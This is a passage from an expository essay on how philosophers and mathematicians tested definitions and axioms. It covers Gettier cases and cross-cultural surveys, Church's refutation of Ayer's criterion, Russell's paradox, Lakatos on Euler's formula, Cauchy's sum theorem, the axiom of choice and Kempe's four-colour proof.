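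Philosophers then tried to find the missing condition. One early suggestion was that the belief must not rest on anything false. This excludes Smith's belief, because he reasoned from the false belief that Jones would get the job. But suppose a man is driving through a district where, unknown to him, nearly all the barns are painted fronts with nothing behind them. He happens to look at the only real barn and thinks "that's a barn". He hasn't reasoned from anything false, yet many philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn, because he would have thought the same about any of the fakes.

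According to Machery and colleagues, philosophers made dozens of such proposals, and none won wide acceptance. Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski and Timothy Williamson, concluded that knowledge can't be analysed at all. More than sixty years later, most philosophers agree that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, but they still disagree about what would be enough.

### Church and Ayer's test for meaning

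Gettier also attacked A. J. Ayer's definition of knowledge, but Ayer was better known for his definition of meaningfulness. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) he tried to show that traditional metaphysics was nonsense. He thought a statement of fact has to make some difference to what people could observe, and that statements about "the Absolute", a supposed ultimate reality, make none. But "make a difference" was hard to define exactly.

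University of Notre Dame's *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) explains why the obvious versions of the criterion fail. If a statement is meaningful only when observations could prove it, then "all men are mortal" is meaningless, because no finite number of observations covers all men. Requiring instead that observations could disprove it makes "there is at least one red swan" meaningless, because there might always be one somewhere else.

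Ayer therefore proposed a weaker test. He counted a statement as meaningful if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation statement that doesn't follow from those premises alone. But he put no limits on the other premises, so, as Isaiah Berlin saw, any sentence could pass. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" passes if the added premise is "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red". Together they entail "this is red", which the added premise doesn't entail by itself.

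In the second edition, in 1946, Ayer restricted the premises. His new definition had two parts:

- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with some observation statements it entails a further observation statement that they don't entail alone.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if together with some premises it entails an observation statement that the premises don't entail alone. Each premise must be analytic (true by meaning alone), directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

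A statement of fact was meaningful if it was verifiable in either way. This seemed to exclude Berlin's extra premise, since nobody had shown it was verifiable.

Church (1949) found a way around the restriction in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, his review of the new edition. His construction starts with any statement S, such as "the Absolute is lazy", and three observation statements, none of which entails another. Let p be "it is raining", q "the kettle is hot" and r "the dog is barking".

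1. Form the statement C: either it is not raining and the kettle is hot, or the dog is barking and the Absolute is not lazy. In symbols, C is (¬p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ ¬S).
2. C is directly verifiable. If we add p, the first half of C must be false, so the second half is true and the dog is barking. So C and p together entail r, which p doesn't entail alone.
3. Now add S to C instead. This time the second half must be false, so the first half is true and the kettle is hot. So S and C together entail q. C is an allowed premise, because it is directly verifiable. Therefore S is indirectly verifiable, unless C already entails q by itself.
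4. Suppose that C does entail q by itself. Then each half of C must entail q, including the second half, r ∧ ¬S. So ¬S and r together entail q, which r doesn't entail alone, and this makes ¬S directly verifiable.

So for any sentence S, either S or its negation passes Ayer's test. If it is nonsense to say the Absolute is lazy, it is presumably also nonsense to say it isn't, so the test doesn't rule out nonsense the way Ayer wanted.

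Church's argument is harder to resist than a similar one by Carl Hempel. Hempel pointed out that "this is red and the Absolute is lazy" passes the test because it entails "this is red". To conclude that "the Absolute is lazy" is itself meaningful, he needed assumptions about how meaning is related to truth and falsity, for example that a sentence is meaningful if and only if it is true or false. Someone defending Ayer might deny these assumptions. Church needed only ordinary logic and three unrelated observation statements, so anyone could check that Ayer's definition had failed.

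This did not refute verificationism, the general idea that the meaning of a factual statement depends on what would count as evidence for it. Ayer's supporters could say that he had expressed a good idea badly, and some of them tried to express it better. Carnap proposed a new criterion in the 1950s, and Crispin Wright was still working on repairs in the 1980s.

Verificationism lost most of its support, but Church was only partly responsible. W. V. Quine argued that observations test statements only in groups, in which case it makes little sense to ask what a single statement predicts. Other critics asked whether Ayer's principle could pass its own test. Ayer replied that he meant it as a definition, but his opponents could decline to adopt it. No proof like Church's settled these disputes. The repeated failure to state the principle precisely is some evidence that the idea behind it was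 wrong, but it could also mean that the idea is hard to state.

### Russell's letter to Frege

Gottlob Frege spent much of his career trying to derive arithmetic from logic. His axioms included Basic Law V, which looks almost trivial. Under it, two concepts have the same extension exactly when they apply to the same things. For example, "triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" apply to the same triangles, so they have the same extension.

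In June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's main work was already at the printer's, Russell wrote to him about a contradiction. Frege treated extensions as objects, so we can ask whether a concept applies to its own extension. The set of all teacups isn't a teacup, so "teacup" doesn't apply to its own extension. But the set of everything that isn't a teacup also isn't a teacup, so "not a teacup" does apply to its own extension.

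Now let R be the concept "is the extension of some concept that doesn't apply to it", and let r be the extension of R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell’s Paradox* derives the contradiction in Frege's system roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that R applies to r. Then r is the extension of some concept f that doesn't apply to r. But r is also the extension of R, so f and R have the same extension. By Law V they apply to the same things, so R doesn't apply to r either. This contradicts what we supposed, so R doesn't apply to r.
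2. But if R doesn't apply to r, then r is the extension of a concept that doesn't apply to it, namely R. That is exactly what it takes for R to apply to r.

Frege had strong reason to resist the contradiction, since it threatened his life's work, but he wrote back conceding that Law V was false and added an appendix about the problem to the volume. A few logicians think that some contradictions are true and can accept this one, but almost everyone else has agreed with Frege.

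Frege found it much harder to say what should replace Law V. In his appendix he asked how to recognise the exceptional cases, and suggested that when we compare the extensions of two concepts, we should ignore whether those extensions themselves fall under the concepts, but this repair failed. Russell arranged concepts in a hierarchy of levels, while Ernst Zermelo allowed a condition to pick out a set only from the members of a set already given. Both approaches block the paradox, so blocking it is no reason to prefer one to the other.

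Frege's larger project also survived in part. Later logicians found that he could have derived arithmetic without Law V, from the principle that there are as many Fs as Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired off one to one. Philosophers still argue about whether this principle belongs to logic, as Frege would have wanted it to.

### Why it is easier to refute than to establish

Ayer, Frege and the philosophers whom Gettier attacked all made universal claims, which a single exception can refute. Establishing such a claim requires ruling out exceptions nobody has thought of yet. Mathematicians can often do this with a proof, but someone defending a definition of an informal concept usually has only the cases people have considered so far.

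People also had to agree on relatively little to accept the refutations. Church proved that if Ayer's definition is right, then either "the Absolute is lazy" or its negation is meaningful. Russell proved that if Law V is true, a contradiction follows. Claims of the form "if A, then B" are much easier to settle than A or B alone, since people can check the reasoning without first agreeing on whether A is true. These two claims refuted their targets only because nobody who defended A was willing to accept B.

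When people do disagree about B, the same kind of argument can leave the disagreement unresolved. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining voters' rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of attractive conditions. People who study voting accept his theorem but still disagree about which condition to give up, much as Hempel and Carnap proposed different remedies after Hempel's proof about confirmation.

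Some successful refutations don't last, however, including two that had neither a proof nor an agreed counterexample behind them. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that no one could define "good" in terms of something like pleasure, because we can always sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. This convinced many philosophers for decades. Many now think the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, because people could once sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. Quine's attack on the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements persuaded a generation of American philosophers, but most respondents to the 2009 survey accepted the distinction.

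Some positive claims have also won acceptance. Some of these are easy to explain because they are only claims that something exists. Gettier, for example, needed just one case to establish that some justified true beliefs are not knowledge. The principle about pairing things off is a more interesting exception, since it applies to every collection. It implies that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number can be paired with its double. Mathematicians accepted the principle even though this result conflicts with the natural thought that a collection is larger than any of its parts.

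Carnap could say that they replaced a vague concept of "as many as" with a more fruitful one, and so never showed that the two matched. This is harder to say about the Church–Turing thesis, because people who accept it usually think the formal definition covers exactly the functions that the informal concept always covered.

### Does everyone share Gettier's judgment?

Anyone can check Church's and Russell's reasoning by logic alone. Gettier's argument also depends on readers agreeing that Smith's justified true belief isn't knowledge, and for decades philosophers assumed that practically everyone would.

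In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested this on university students. Most students from Western backgrounds denied that the person in a Gettier case had knowledge, but only 43% of those from East Asian backgrounds and 39% of those from South Asian backgrounds did so. If philosophers' judgments about knowledge merely reflected where they grew up, it would be hard to see why a definition of knowledge should have to fit them.

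Each of the two Asian groups had only 23 students, though, so two more denials in the first group and three more in the second would have produced majorities. The students also read the stories in English. Several other researchers later looked for the same differences between groups and failed to find them.

Machery and colleagues, including Stich, questioned 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, hasn't come home, so he phones the local hospitals. One tells him it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. That patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife is in another hospital after a heart attack. So Paul's belief that his wife is in hospital is true, but only by luck.

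The researchers asked about knowledge in two ways. The plain question was whether the person knew. The contrastive question was whether he knew, or felt as if he knew but didn't. They excluded people who considered the belief in any of the stories unjustified, since a Gettier case needs a justified belief. This and other checks reduced the sample to 245.

On the plain question, only about a third of the Bengali speakers in India denied knowledge in the Gettier cases, a significantly lower share than in other countries in most comparisons. On the contrastive question, most people in each of the four countries denied knowledge, and the countries did not differ significantly. Machery and colleagues suggest that the usual Bengali word for "know" doesn't always distinguish knowing from believing.

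Even if the wording of the contrastive question encourages people to deny knowledge, it can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also included a story about a man looking at a red table in good light, and on both questions people were far more willing to say that he knew the table was red. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman had complained of a similar bias in an earlier study.

Machery, Stich and colleagues later ran a larger study, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*. They told the hospital story in 17 languages at 24 sites and analysed answers from 2,230 of the 2,838 people they recruited. On the contrastive question, a majority, typically between 70% and 90%, denied knowledge at 23 of the sites. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, too few to tell us much.

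The answers to the plain question were much more mixed. At five sites, including those in France and Italy, a clear majority said Paul did know, and at roughly half of the sites the split was close enough to even that chance could explain the difference. Machery and colleagues think the judgment holds across cultures, and that people often use "know" loosely when nothing prompts them to be strict. This is plausible, but it means that the agreement depends on how the question is asked.

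They also found differences between individuals. The odds of agreeing with Gettier were two to three times as high for people who got full marks on a short reasoning test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, as for people who got none right. This gives some support to philosophers who say careful thought leads to their answer. But conscientious people were less likely to agree with Gettier. The researchers give the example that if 80% of the least conscientious people denied that Paul knew, only about 60% of the most conscientious would. It is hard to see why conscientiousness should make someone better or worse at recognising knowledge.

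The particular story matters too. In 2015 John Turri and colleagues wrote one about Darrel, who correctly identifies an animal although almost all the animals around it belong to a species that looks nearly the same. This resembles the case of the real barn among fakes. They found no significant difference in how often people said that Darrel knew between this story and an ordinary version without the lookalikes.

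Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this story and two others on 4,724 people in 19 regions. Across the three stories, participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases than in Gettier cases, but Darrel's story produced the smallest effect, about the size Turri's team had seen.

Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, studied another difference between stories, whether the character's evidence is authentic or only apparent. Suppose a woman leaves her watch on a table, and a thief swaps it for a different one. Her evidence that there is a watch on the table is authentic. If she had instead seen a plastic imitation while a real watch lay hidden under a newspaper, her evidence would have been only apparent. People tend to attribute knowledge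 less often when the evidence is only apparent, but not all of the experiments found the same pattern in the United States and India.

### Is agreement about cases evidence?

People's judgments about cases are some of the best evidence of what they mean by "know". Linguists use similar evidence when they ask Bengali speakers whether a Bengali sentence is grammatical. On this view, if two groups really did judge Gettier cases differently, they would most likely have different concepts of knowledge, and neither group would have to be wrong.

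But people can give the same answer without sharing a concept. Machery and colleagues point out that every culture might require something beyond justified true belief for knowledge, but not the same thing. People may also be answering different questions. Ernest Sosa suggested this about the 2001 results, since readers fill in a story's details themselves, and those from different backgrounds may do so differently. Readers who agree may also be answering different questions. One may say Paul lacks knowledge because he was lucky, and another because he should have asked the hospital for Mary's date of birth. The second reader is objecting to Paul's justification, which is why the researchers asked about justification separately.

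Many philosophers want to know what knowledge is, and they don't think a vote among speakers could settle that. For them, the cross-cultural results mainly count against the possibility that the judgment is a mistake English-speaking philosophers picked up from their own culture. People everywhere might still tend to misjudge such cases, just as people everywhere once thought the Earth stood still.

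Chisholm's change of mind is better evidence than a headcount, because he could have kept his published definition by insisting that Smith knew about the coins, but he revised it instead.

The barn case is less secure because ordinary people respond so weakly to Darrel's story. Philosophers used the barn case as a counterexample to the proposal that knowledge is justified true belief that doesn't rest on anything false. If the driver does know that he is looking at a barn, the case isn't a counterexample, though the proposal faces other objections.

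## How did mathematics settle definitions and axioms that could not be proved?

A proof starts from definitions and axioms, so it can't show that they were the right ones. Much good mathematics is also *pre-formal*, meaning people did it before they had fixed their definitions or agreed on what counted as a proof. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century, but mathematicians only settled on exact definitions of limits and continuity in the nineteenth. Until then they were in something like the position of a philosopher asking what knowledge is, yet they mostly reached lasting agreement.

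### Euler's formula

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a pyramid with a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, told the story of this formula as an argument between a teacher and his pupils, and put the real mathematicians in the footnotes. The teacher begins with a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave in 1811:

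1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The number of faces has gone down by one, so we now have to show that V − E + F = 1. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
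3. Take the triangles away one at a time, starting from the outside. Each time we lose either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. The total stays the same again, and the last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Many mathematicians thought this put the formula beyond doubt. But the third step can fail, because removing the triangles in a bad order can split the network in two and change the total. Lakatos calls this a *local* counterexample, since it refutes a step of the proof but not the formula, which still holds for the cube. A *global* counterexample refutes the formula itself.

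Simon Lhuilier published global counterexamples in 1812–13. He got the idea for one, a cube with a cubic hollow, from a mineral collection in which some crystals contained other crystals. Another was a solid with a tunnel through it, like a picture frame.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
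| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Small cube on the middle of a larger cube's top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Kepler's star solid, with 12 five-pointed stars as faces | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |

The count for the frame includes the diagonal joints at its corners. Without them, the front and back are each a single ring-shaped face, and the frame satisfies the formula only by accident, since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.

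### What to do with a counterexample

One response was to deny that these objects are polyhedra, the solids the formula is meant to cover. Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*. Ernest de Jonquières, who was still defending the formula in 1890, said that the hollow cube was two polyhedra, because a point can't travel from the outer surface to the inner one. To exclude the frame, he proposed a complicated rule about how planes cut a solid, but according to Lakatos this rule also excludes some solids that have no tunnel. Ludwig Schläfli rejected Kepler's star solid because it did not satisfy V − E + F = 2. If everyone defined polyhedra as solids that satisfy the formula, it would be true by definition and we would learn nothing from it.

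The star solid doesn't have to be a counterexample. *Euler's theorem under the microscope* gives another way to count it, taking only the visible triangles as faces, so that 32 vertices − 90 edges + 60 faces = 2.

Another response was to restrict the theorem to solids where it seemed safe, such as convex ones, which have no dents or holes. Cauchy's proof can be made to work for all convex solids. But the formula also holds for an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2), which isn't convex, so this restriction excludes solids that satisfy the formula along with those that don't. It also doesn't explain why the formula holds for the L-shaped block.

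Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof and ask which step had failed. If we cut one face out of the picture frame or the hollow cube, the rest won't lie flat. The surface of the small cube on top of a larger one does lie flat, but the top of the larger cube is now a ring. A line from the outside of a ring to the inside doesn't divide it in two, so the second step adds an edge without adding a face. Adding a condition for each failure gives a better theorem: V − E + F = 2 for every solid whose surface lies flat once we remove a face, provided that none of its faces has a hole.

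*Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (2015), a reissued appendix to Lakatos's later book, describes a general pattern. Someone makes a conjecture and gives a rough proof. When a counterexample turns up, mathematicians look for the "guilty lemma", the step in the proof that the counterexample refutes. They then make that step a condition of the theorem, which often produces a new concept.

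Here the new concept was roughly a surface we can deform into a sphere. Mathematicians later found that a connected closed surface with g tunnels gives 2 − 2g, as long as its faces have no holes. The picture frame has one tunnel, so it gives 0. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each of which gives 2. Even the star solid fits, with g = 4, if we ignore the places where its faces pass through each other. So the new theorem explains the counterexamples to the old one.

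### Did it happen that way?

Lakatos admitted that his dialogue was a "rationally reconstructed" history, and his own footnotes show how far it departs from what happened. Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809 that the formula fails for the star solid, two years before the proof that the dialogue puts before every counterexample. Johann Hessel rediscovered the hollow cube in 1832, and Poinsot still didn't know about the picture frame in 1858. Mathematicians took most of a century to do what the pupils do in a few lessons, partly because they hadn't read each other's work.

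People also disagree about what drove the change. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a post on a mathematics blog, accepts that the formula picked out something worth studying, but objects to Lakatos crediting changes of this kind to his method of proofs and refutations. The objection seems fair, because mathematicians also find good definitions in ways other than repairing proofs. Bernhard Riemann, for example, needed to study how surfaces are connected for his work on complex functions, and would have needed to even if nobody had ever tested the formula on a picture frame.

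### Cauchy's sum theorem

Cauchy made a similar mistake about continuous functions, whose graphs have no jumps. He claimed in an 1821 textbook that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite total at every point, the total is continuous too.

In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel replied that this theorem seemed to have exceptions. His example was the series

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is continuous, and between −π and π the series adds up to x/2. Just below x = π the total is close to π/2, or about 1.57. At π every term is zero, so the total is 0, and just above π it is close to −1.57.

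To see what went wrong, let s(x) be the total, sₙ(x) the sum of the first n terms, and rₙ(x) the remainder. Cauchy wanted to show that s(x) changes very little when we move a small distance h, so he split the change into three parts:

s(x + h) − s(x) = [sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)] + rₙ(x + h) − rₙ(x)

We can make the part in square brackets small by choosing a small h, and each remainder small by choosing a large n. But nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* explains that how small h must be depends on n, and how large n must be depends on h, so there may be no h and n that satisfy both conditions.

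The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, show the problem more simply. They form a sequence, not a sum, but the same reasoning applies. At x = 1 every power is 1, while for any smaller x the powers shrink towards 0, so the limit has a jump at x = 1. At x = 0.9, the first power below 0.1 is the 22nd. At 0.99 it is the 230th, and at 0.999 it is the 2,302nd. The power needed grows without limit as x approaches 1, so no single power is below 0.1 for every x less than 1.

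The concept of uniform convergence rules this out:

- A series *converges pointwise* if, for every x and every ε > 0, there is an N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε whenever n ≥ N.
- It *converges uniformly* if, for every ε > 0, there is an N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for every x whenever n ≥ N.

Pointwise and uniform convergence differ only in whether N can depend on x. If the convergence is uniform, we can choose an n that makes the remainder less than ε/3 everywhere. The sum of the first n terms is continuous, so we can then choose h small enough that this sum changes by less than ε/3 between x and x + h. That change and the remainders at x and x + h add up to less than ε, so Cauchy's argument works.

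Philipp Seidel diagnosed the fault in 1847, and Lakatos used the episode as his second example of a guilty lemma. But mathematicians didn't have to adopt uniform convergence in response, because equicontinuity also repairs the argument, according to nLab. Requiring uniform convergence also excludes some cases where the conclusion is true. For example, the functions xⁿ − x²ⁿ shrink to 0 at every point from 0 to 1, so their limit is continuous. But each reaches ¼ somewhere in between, so they don't converge uniformly.

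Uniform convergence was still worth having because it was useful elsewhere. If a series of continuous functions converges uniformly on a finite interval, we can integrate it by integrating each term and adding the results, which isn't always possible otherwise. Carnap would have called the concept fruitful. It also had more than one source. Christoph Gudermann had noticed this kind of convergence in 1838, and his student Karl Weierstrass was using it by 1841, several years before Seidel examined Cauchy's proof.

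According to *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021), Cauchy said nothing about the theorem for decades. In 1853 he published a version that required the sum of the later terms to be "always" infinitely small. He tested it on a series much like Abel's by looking at the remainder at x = 1/n. As n grows, this remainder approaches about 0.62 instead of 0, so he concluded that the series didn't meet his condition.

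Historians still disagree about whether Cauchy changed his theorem or only explained what he meant. Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, argue that his reasoning in 1853 fits modern theories of infinitely small numbers better than Weierstrass's definitions. If "always" covers values of x that are infinitely close to ordinary numbers, his condition amounts to uniform convergence. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) reports a reading in which the 1853 theorem is correct and the 1821 one is not. Lakatos partly changed his mind and came to think that Cauchy had a different idea of what the number line contains.

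Historians dispute whether Cauchy meant uniform or pointwise convergence, but mathematicians don't need to settle this. They have a proof of the theorem for uniform convergence and a counterexample for pointwise convergence.

### The axiom of choice

Mathematicians could study both kinds of convergence without choosing between them. They found it harder to leave the choice of axioms open, because they rely on axioms to prove everything else.

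The *axiom of choice* states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to select one member from each. In Russell's illustration, we can select one shoe from each of infinitely many pairs by always taking the left one. We have no such rule for infinitely many pairs of socks, because nothing distinguishes one sock in a pair from the other, but according to the axiom a selection still exists.

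In 1904 Ernst Zermelo used this principle to prove that every set has a *well-ordering*, an order in which every non-empty part of the set has a first member. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are well-ordered in their usual order, but the real numbers are not, because the real numbers above zero have no first member.

Zermelo began with a selection that picks one member from every non-empty part of a set M. He ordered M by putting first the member picked from the whole of M, then the member picked from what remains, and so on, if necessary beyond any infinite sequence. If this stopped with members left over, the selection would pick another, so the ordering must include all of M. The full proof makes "and so on" precise by showing that the partial orderings built this way all fit together.

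Émile Borel objected that Zermelo was making uncountably many arbitrary choices, too many to list even in an infinite sequence, and thought such reasoning had no place in mathematics. Henri Lebesgue doubted that anyone could prove something exists without defining it, and Zermelo had not defined a well-ordering of the real numbers. Logicians later gave Lebesgue's objection some support by showing that if the usual axioms are consistent, nobody can define a particular ordering of the real numbers and prove from those axioms that it is a well-ordering.

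But Borel and Lebesgue had relied on choices themselves without noticing. In 1898 Borel argued that every infinite set contains an infinite sequence of different members, because we can take one, then another, and never run out. He gave no rule for which member to take. Lebesgue extended the idea of length to complicated sets of numbers. To show that the combined length of infinitely many separate sets is the sum of their lengths, he covered each set with small intervals, and had to choose a covering for each. Wacław Sierpiński later catalogued many uses of such choices.

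This was embarrassing, but it didn't refute Borel. Both arguments need only a sequence of choices, so he could have accepted them and still rejected Zermelo's. The problem was more awkward for Lebesgue, who objected to any choice that nobody had defined.

Zermelo replied to critics of the axiom of choice in 1908 that mathematicians had long used it and couldn't prove many important theorems without it. Algebraists came to agree. Bartel van der Waerden left the axiom out of the second edition of his algebra textbook, then put it back in the third after colleagues protested.

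The axiom also has consequences that people find hard to believe. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to show that we can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and rearrange them into two balls of the original size. Nobody could cut a real ball this way, since some of the pieces are so scattered that they cannot be assigned a volume.

Mathematicians could not settle whether to accept the axiom of choice by proving or disproving it from the other usual axioms of set theory. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that if those axioms are consistent, they remain so when we add the axiom of choice. Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that the same is true when we add its negation.

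Gödel suggested in 1947 that an axiom might deserve acceptance because of its consequences, even if it isn't obvious. He thought the best evidence would be results that the axiom made much easier to prove but that people could also verify without it. Physicists accept theories for similar reasons. The philosopher Penelope Maddy later distinguished *intrinsic* support for an axiom, which comes from the concept of a set, from *extrinsic* support, which comes from what the axiom lets us prove. Much of the support for the axiom of choice was extrinsic.

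The comparison with physics has limits, though. A false prediction can count against a physical theory, but a failed calculation about whole numbers could never count against the axiom of choice without counting equally against the other axioms. This is because Gödel's work implies that anything we can prove about whole numbers with the axiom of choice we can also prove without it. The same result makes the axiom safe to use in arithmetic.

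Mathematicians also have more than one useful axiom to choose from. In the 1960s set theorists began to study the axiom of determinacy, which contradicts the axiom of choice and implies that every set of real numbers has a length in Lebesgue's sense. Someone who dislikes Banach and Tarski's result might prefer the axiom of determinacy. So the success of the axiom of choice is good evidence that mathematicians are better off having it, but much weaker evidence that it is true.

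### When mathematicians accepted too much

Kempe's faulty proof that four colours are enough for any map began with Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of meeting points, E the number of borders and F the number of countries, counting the area around the map as a country. Suppose that exactly three countries meet at every meeting point. Each border has two ends, so 3V = 2E. Each border also separates two countries, so if every country had at least six borders, 6F would be at most 2E. V − E + F would then be at most ⅔E − E + ⅓E = 0, which contradicts Euler's formula. So at least one country has no more than five neighbours.

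Kempe removed such a country, assumed that four colours were enough for the rest of the map, and tried to put it back. This is easy unless its neighbours already use all four colours. In that case he started from, say, a red neighbour, followed the chain of red and green countries connected to it, and swapped the two colours along the chain. If the chain didn't include a green neighbour of the missing country, he could now colour the missing country red.

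When a country had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes had to make two colour swaps. Each swap was safe by itself, but the first could break the chain of countries that kept the second from spreading too far. Heawood drew a map on which this happened.

Heawood's map was a local counterexample in Lakatos's sense, because it broke Kempe's proof but could still be coloured with four colours. No map needs a fifth colour, so no counterexample to the theorem itself could have alerted people to the error. Abel could find the fault in Cauchy's theorem from its statement, but finding the fault in Kempe's proof required reading it very carefully. Peter Guthrie Tait published another proof in 1880, which also turned out to have a gap.

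Much of Kempe's work survived. Heawood used it to show that five colours are always enough, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used Kempe's chains in their computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976.

The Italian school of algebraic geometry had trouble on a larger scale. From the 1890s, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and later Francesco Severi studied curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations. They made remarkable discoveries, but often reasoned about typical cases and trusted their intuition about the exceptions. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics*, say that the school "collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation". In 1946, André Weil still felt he had to defend his interest in the subject.

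Weil, Oscar Zariski and others rebuilt the subject on new algebraic foundations. Many of the Italian results turned out to be right, but other mathematicians couldn't tell which ones were reliable. In 1921, for example, Severi claimed that we can gradually deform any plane curve of a certain kind into any other with the same degree and number of crossings. His proof was inadequate, but Joe Harris proved the claim in 1986.

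### What kept informal mathematics reliable?

Jaffe and Quinn worried in 1993 that this could happen again. Physicists such as Edward Witten were making exciting mathematical claims without proving them, and some mathematicians wanted to work the same way. Jaffe and Quinn argued that proof has the same role in mathematics as experiment has in physics, and that speculation goes wrong without it.

They were especially concerned about credit. If a famous mathematician announces a theorem without a full proof, anyone who supplies the proof seems only to be filling in details, so few people bother. The topologist William Thurston had announced an important theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing the whole proof, and they said this had become a roadblock for many researchers.

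They would allow speculation, but they wanted authors to call an unproved claim a "conjecture" instead of a "theorem" and to leave much of the credit for whoever proved it.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston replied that mathematics doesn't get its reliability mainly from people checking formal arguments. He said people are not very good at checking every step, but quite good at noticing where an idea is weak. As a student, he found that experts knew which published theorems were false and which proofs were incomplete, even though nobody had written this down. He described the foundations of mathematics as shakier than the rest of it, and said most mathematicians adhere to principles they know to be "polite fictions".

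His own career gave him reasons to doubt that publishing full proofs is enough. As a young man he proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published the most important ones in the conventional style. Within a few years people were leaving the field. They found the papers hard to follow and thought he would soon solve everything anyway. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to explain how he thought and sent his notes to about 1,200 people.

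*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he was defending his own work. But other mathematicians later published full proofs of his theorem, and in 2002–03 Grigori Perelman proved the much more general conjecture that Thurston had made. So Thurston was right about the mathematics, although Jaffe and Quinn could reply that people had found it hard to build on a proof they couldn't read.

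One of Thurston's examples turned out to support both sides. He observed that experts quickly came to believe Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. When referees checked them, they found a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor took until 1994 to get around. The experts had judged the main ideas well, but only the detailed check showed that the proof was incomplete.

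Jaffe and Quinn's labels wouldn't have helped in Kempe's case, because he published his argument in full and believed it was a proof. But Thurston's community of critical readers also took eleven years to notice the problem, perhaps because too few of them were reading critically. Other people's scrutiny can only improve a proof if they have some reason to look for mistakes in it.

### Checks that philosophers often lack

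Mathematicians could test many claims on examples even before they had settled their definitions. Anyone who doubted Lhuilier could count the corners, edges and faces of a picture frame and confirm that 16 − 32 + 16 is 0, even if they still disputed whether the frame was a polyhedron. Philosophers who disagree about whether Smith has knowledge in Gettier's example have nothing similar to count.

Mathematicians could also keep working without settling what a word meant. Someone who excludes picture frames from the polyhedra and someone who includes them can accept the same theorems, as long as each theorem states its conditions. Philosophers can make their conditions explicit too, but this often leaves the original question unanswered. Someone who wants to know what knowledge is won't be satisfied to learn that one definition includes Smith's belief and another excludes it.

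A failed proof was also useful, because mathematicians could look for the step that failed. Philosophers trying to repair the definition of knowledge had no such proof to check, so they mostly excluded one awkward case at a time, much as de Jonquières did with polyhedra. This may be partly why none of their repairs won wide acceptance.

Finally, mathematicians use each other's theorems, so a false one may eventually lead to a contradiction or a wrong calculation somewhere else. This check isn't very dependable. It could never have exposed the error in Kempe's proof, since his theorem was true, and it was slow to expose the Italian geometers' errors. Philosophers rarely have even this check, because although they also build on each other's ideas, they can usually blame another premise when the result looks wrong.

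These checks work best when mathematicians are free to change a concept. Mathematicians didn't much mind that uniform convergence wasn't exactly what people had meant by convergence before. They had less freedom with the Church–Turing thesis because it is a claim about a concept people already had.

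## How did the Church–Turing thesis come to be accepted?

The Church–Turing thesis is about working by rote, which people had done for thousands of years before anyone tried to define it. For example, children learn to add long numbers by adding the digits in each column, starting from the right, and carrying when a total reaches ten. A child who follows the rules correctly gets the right answer even without knowing why they work. Before electronic machines took over, many thousands of people were employed as "computers" to do calculations like this.

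Logicians call such a procedure an *effective method*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions:

- The method consists of finitely many exact instructions.
- Anyone who follows them without error gets the result in finitely many steps.
- A person could follow them, at least in principle, with nothing but pencil and paper.
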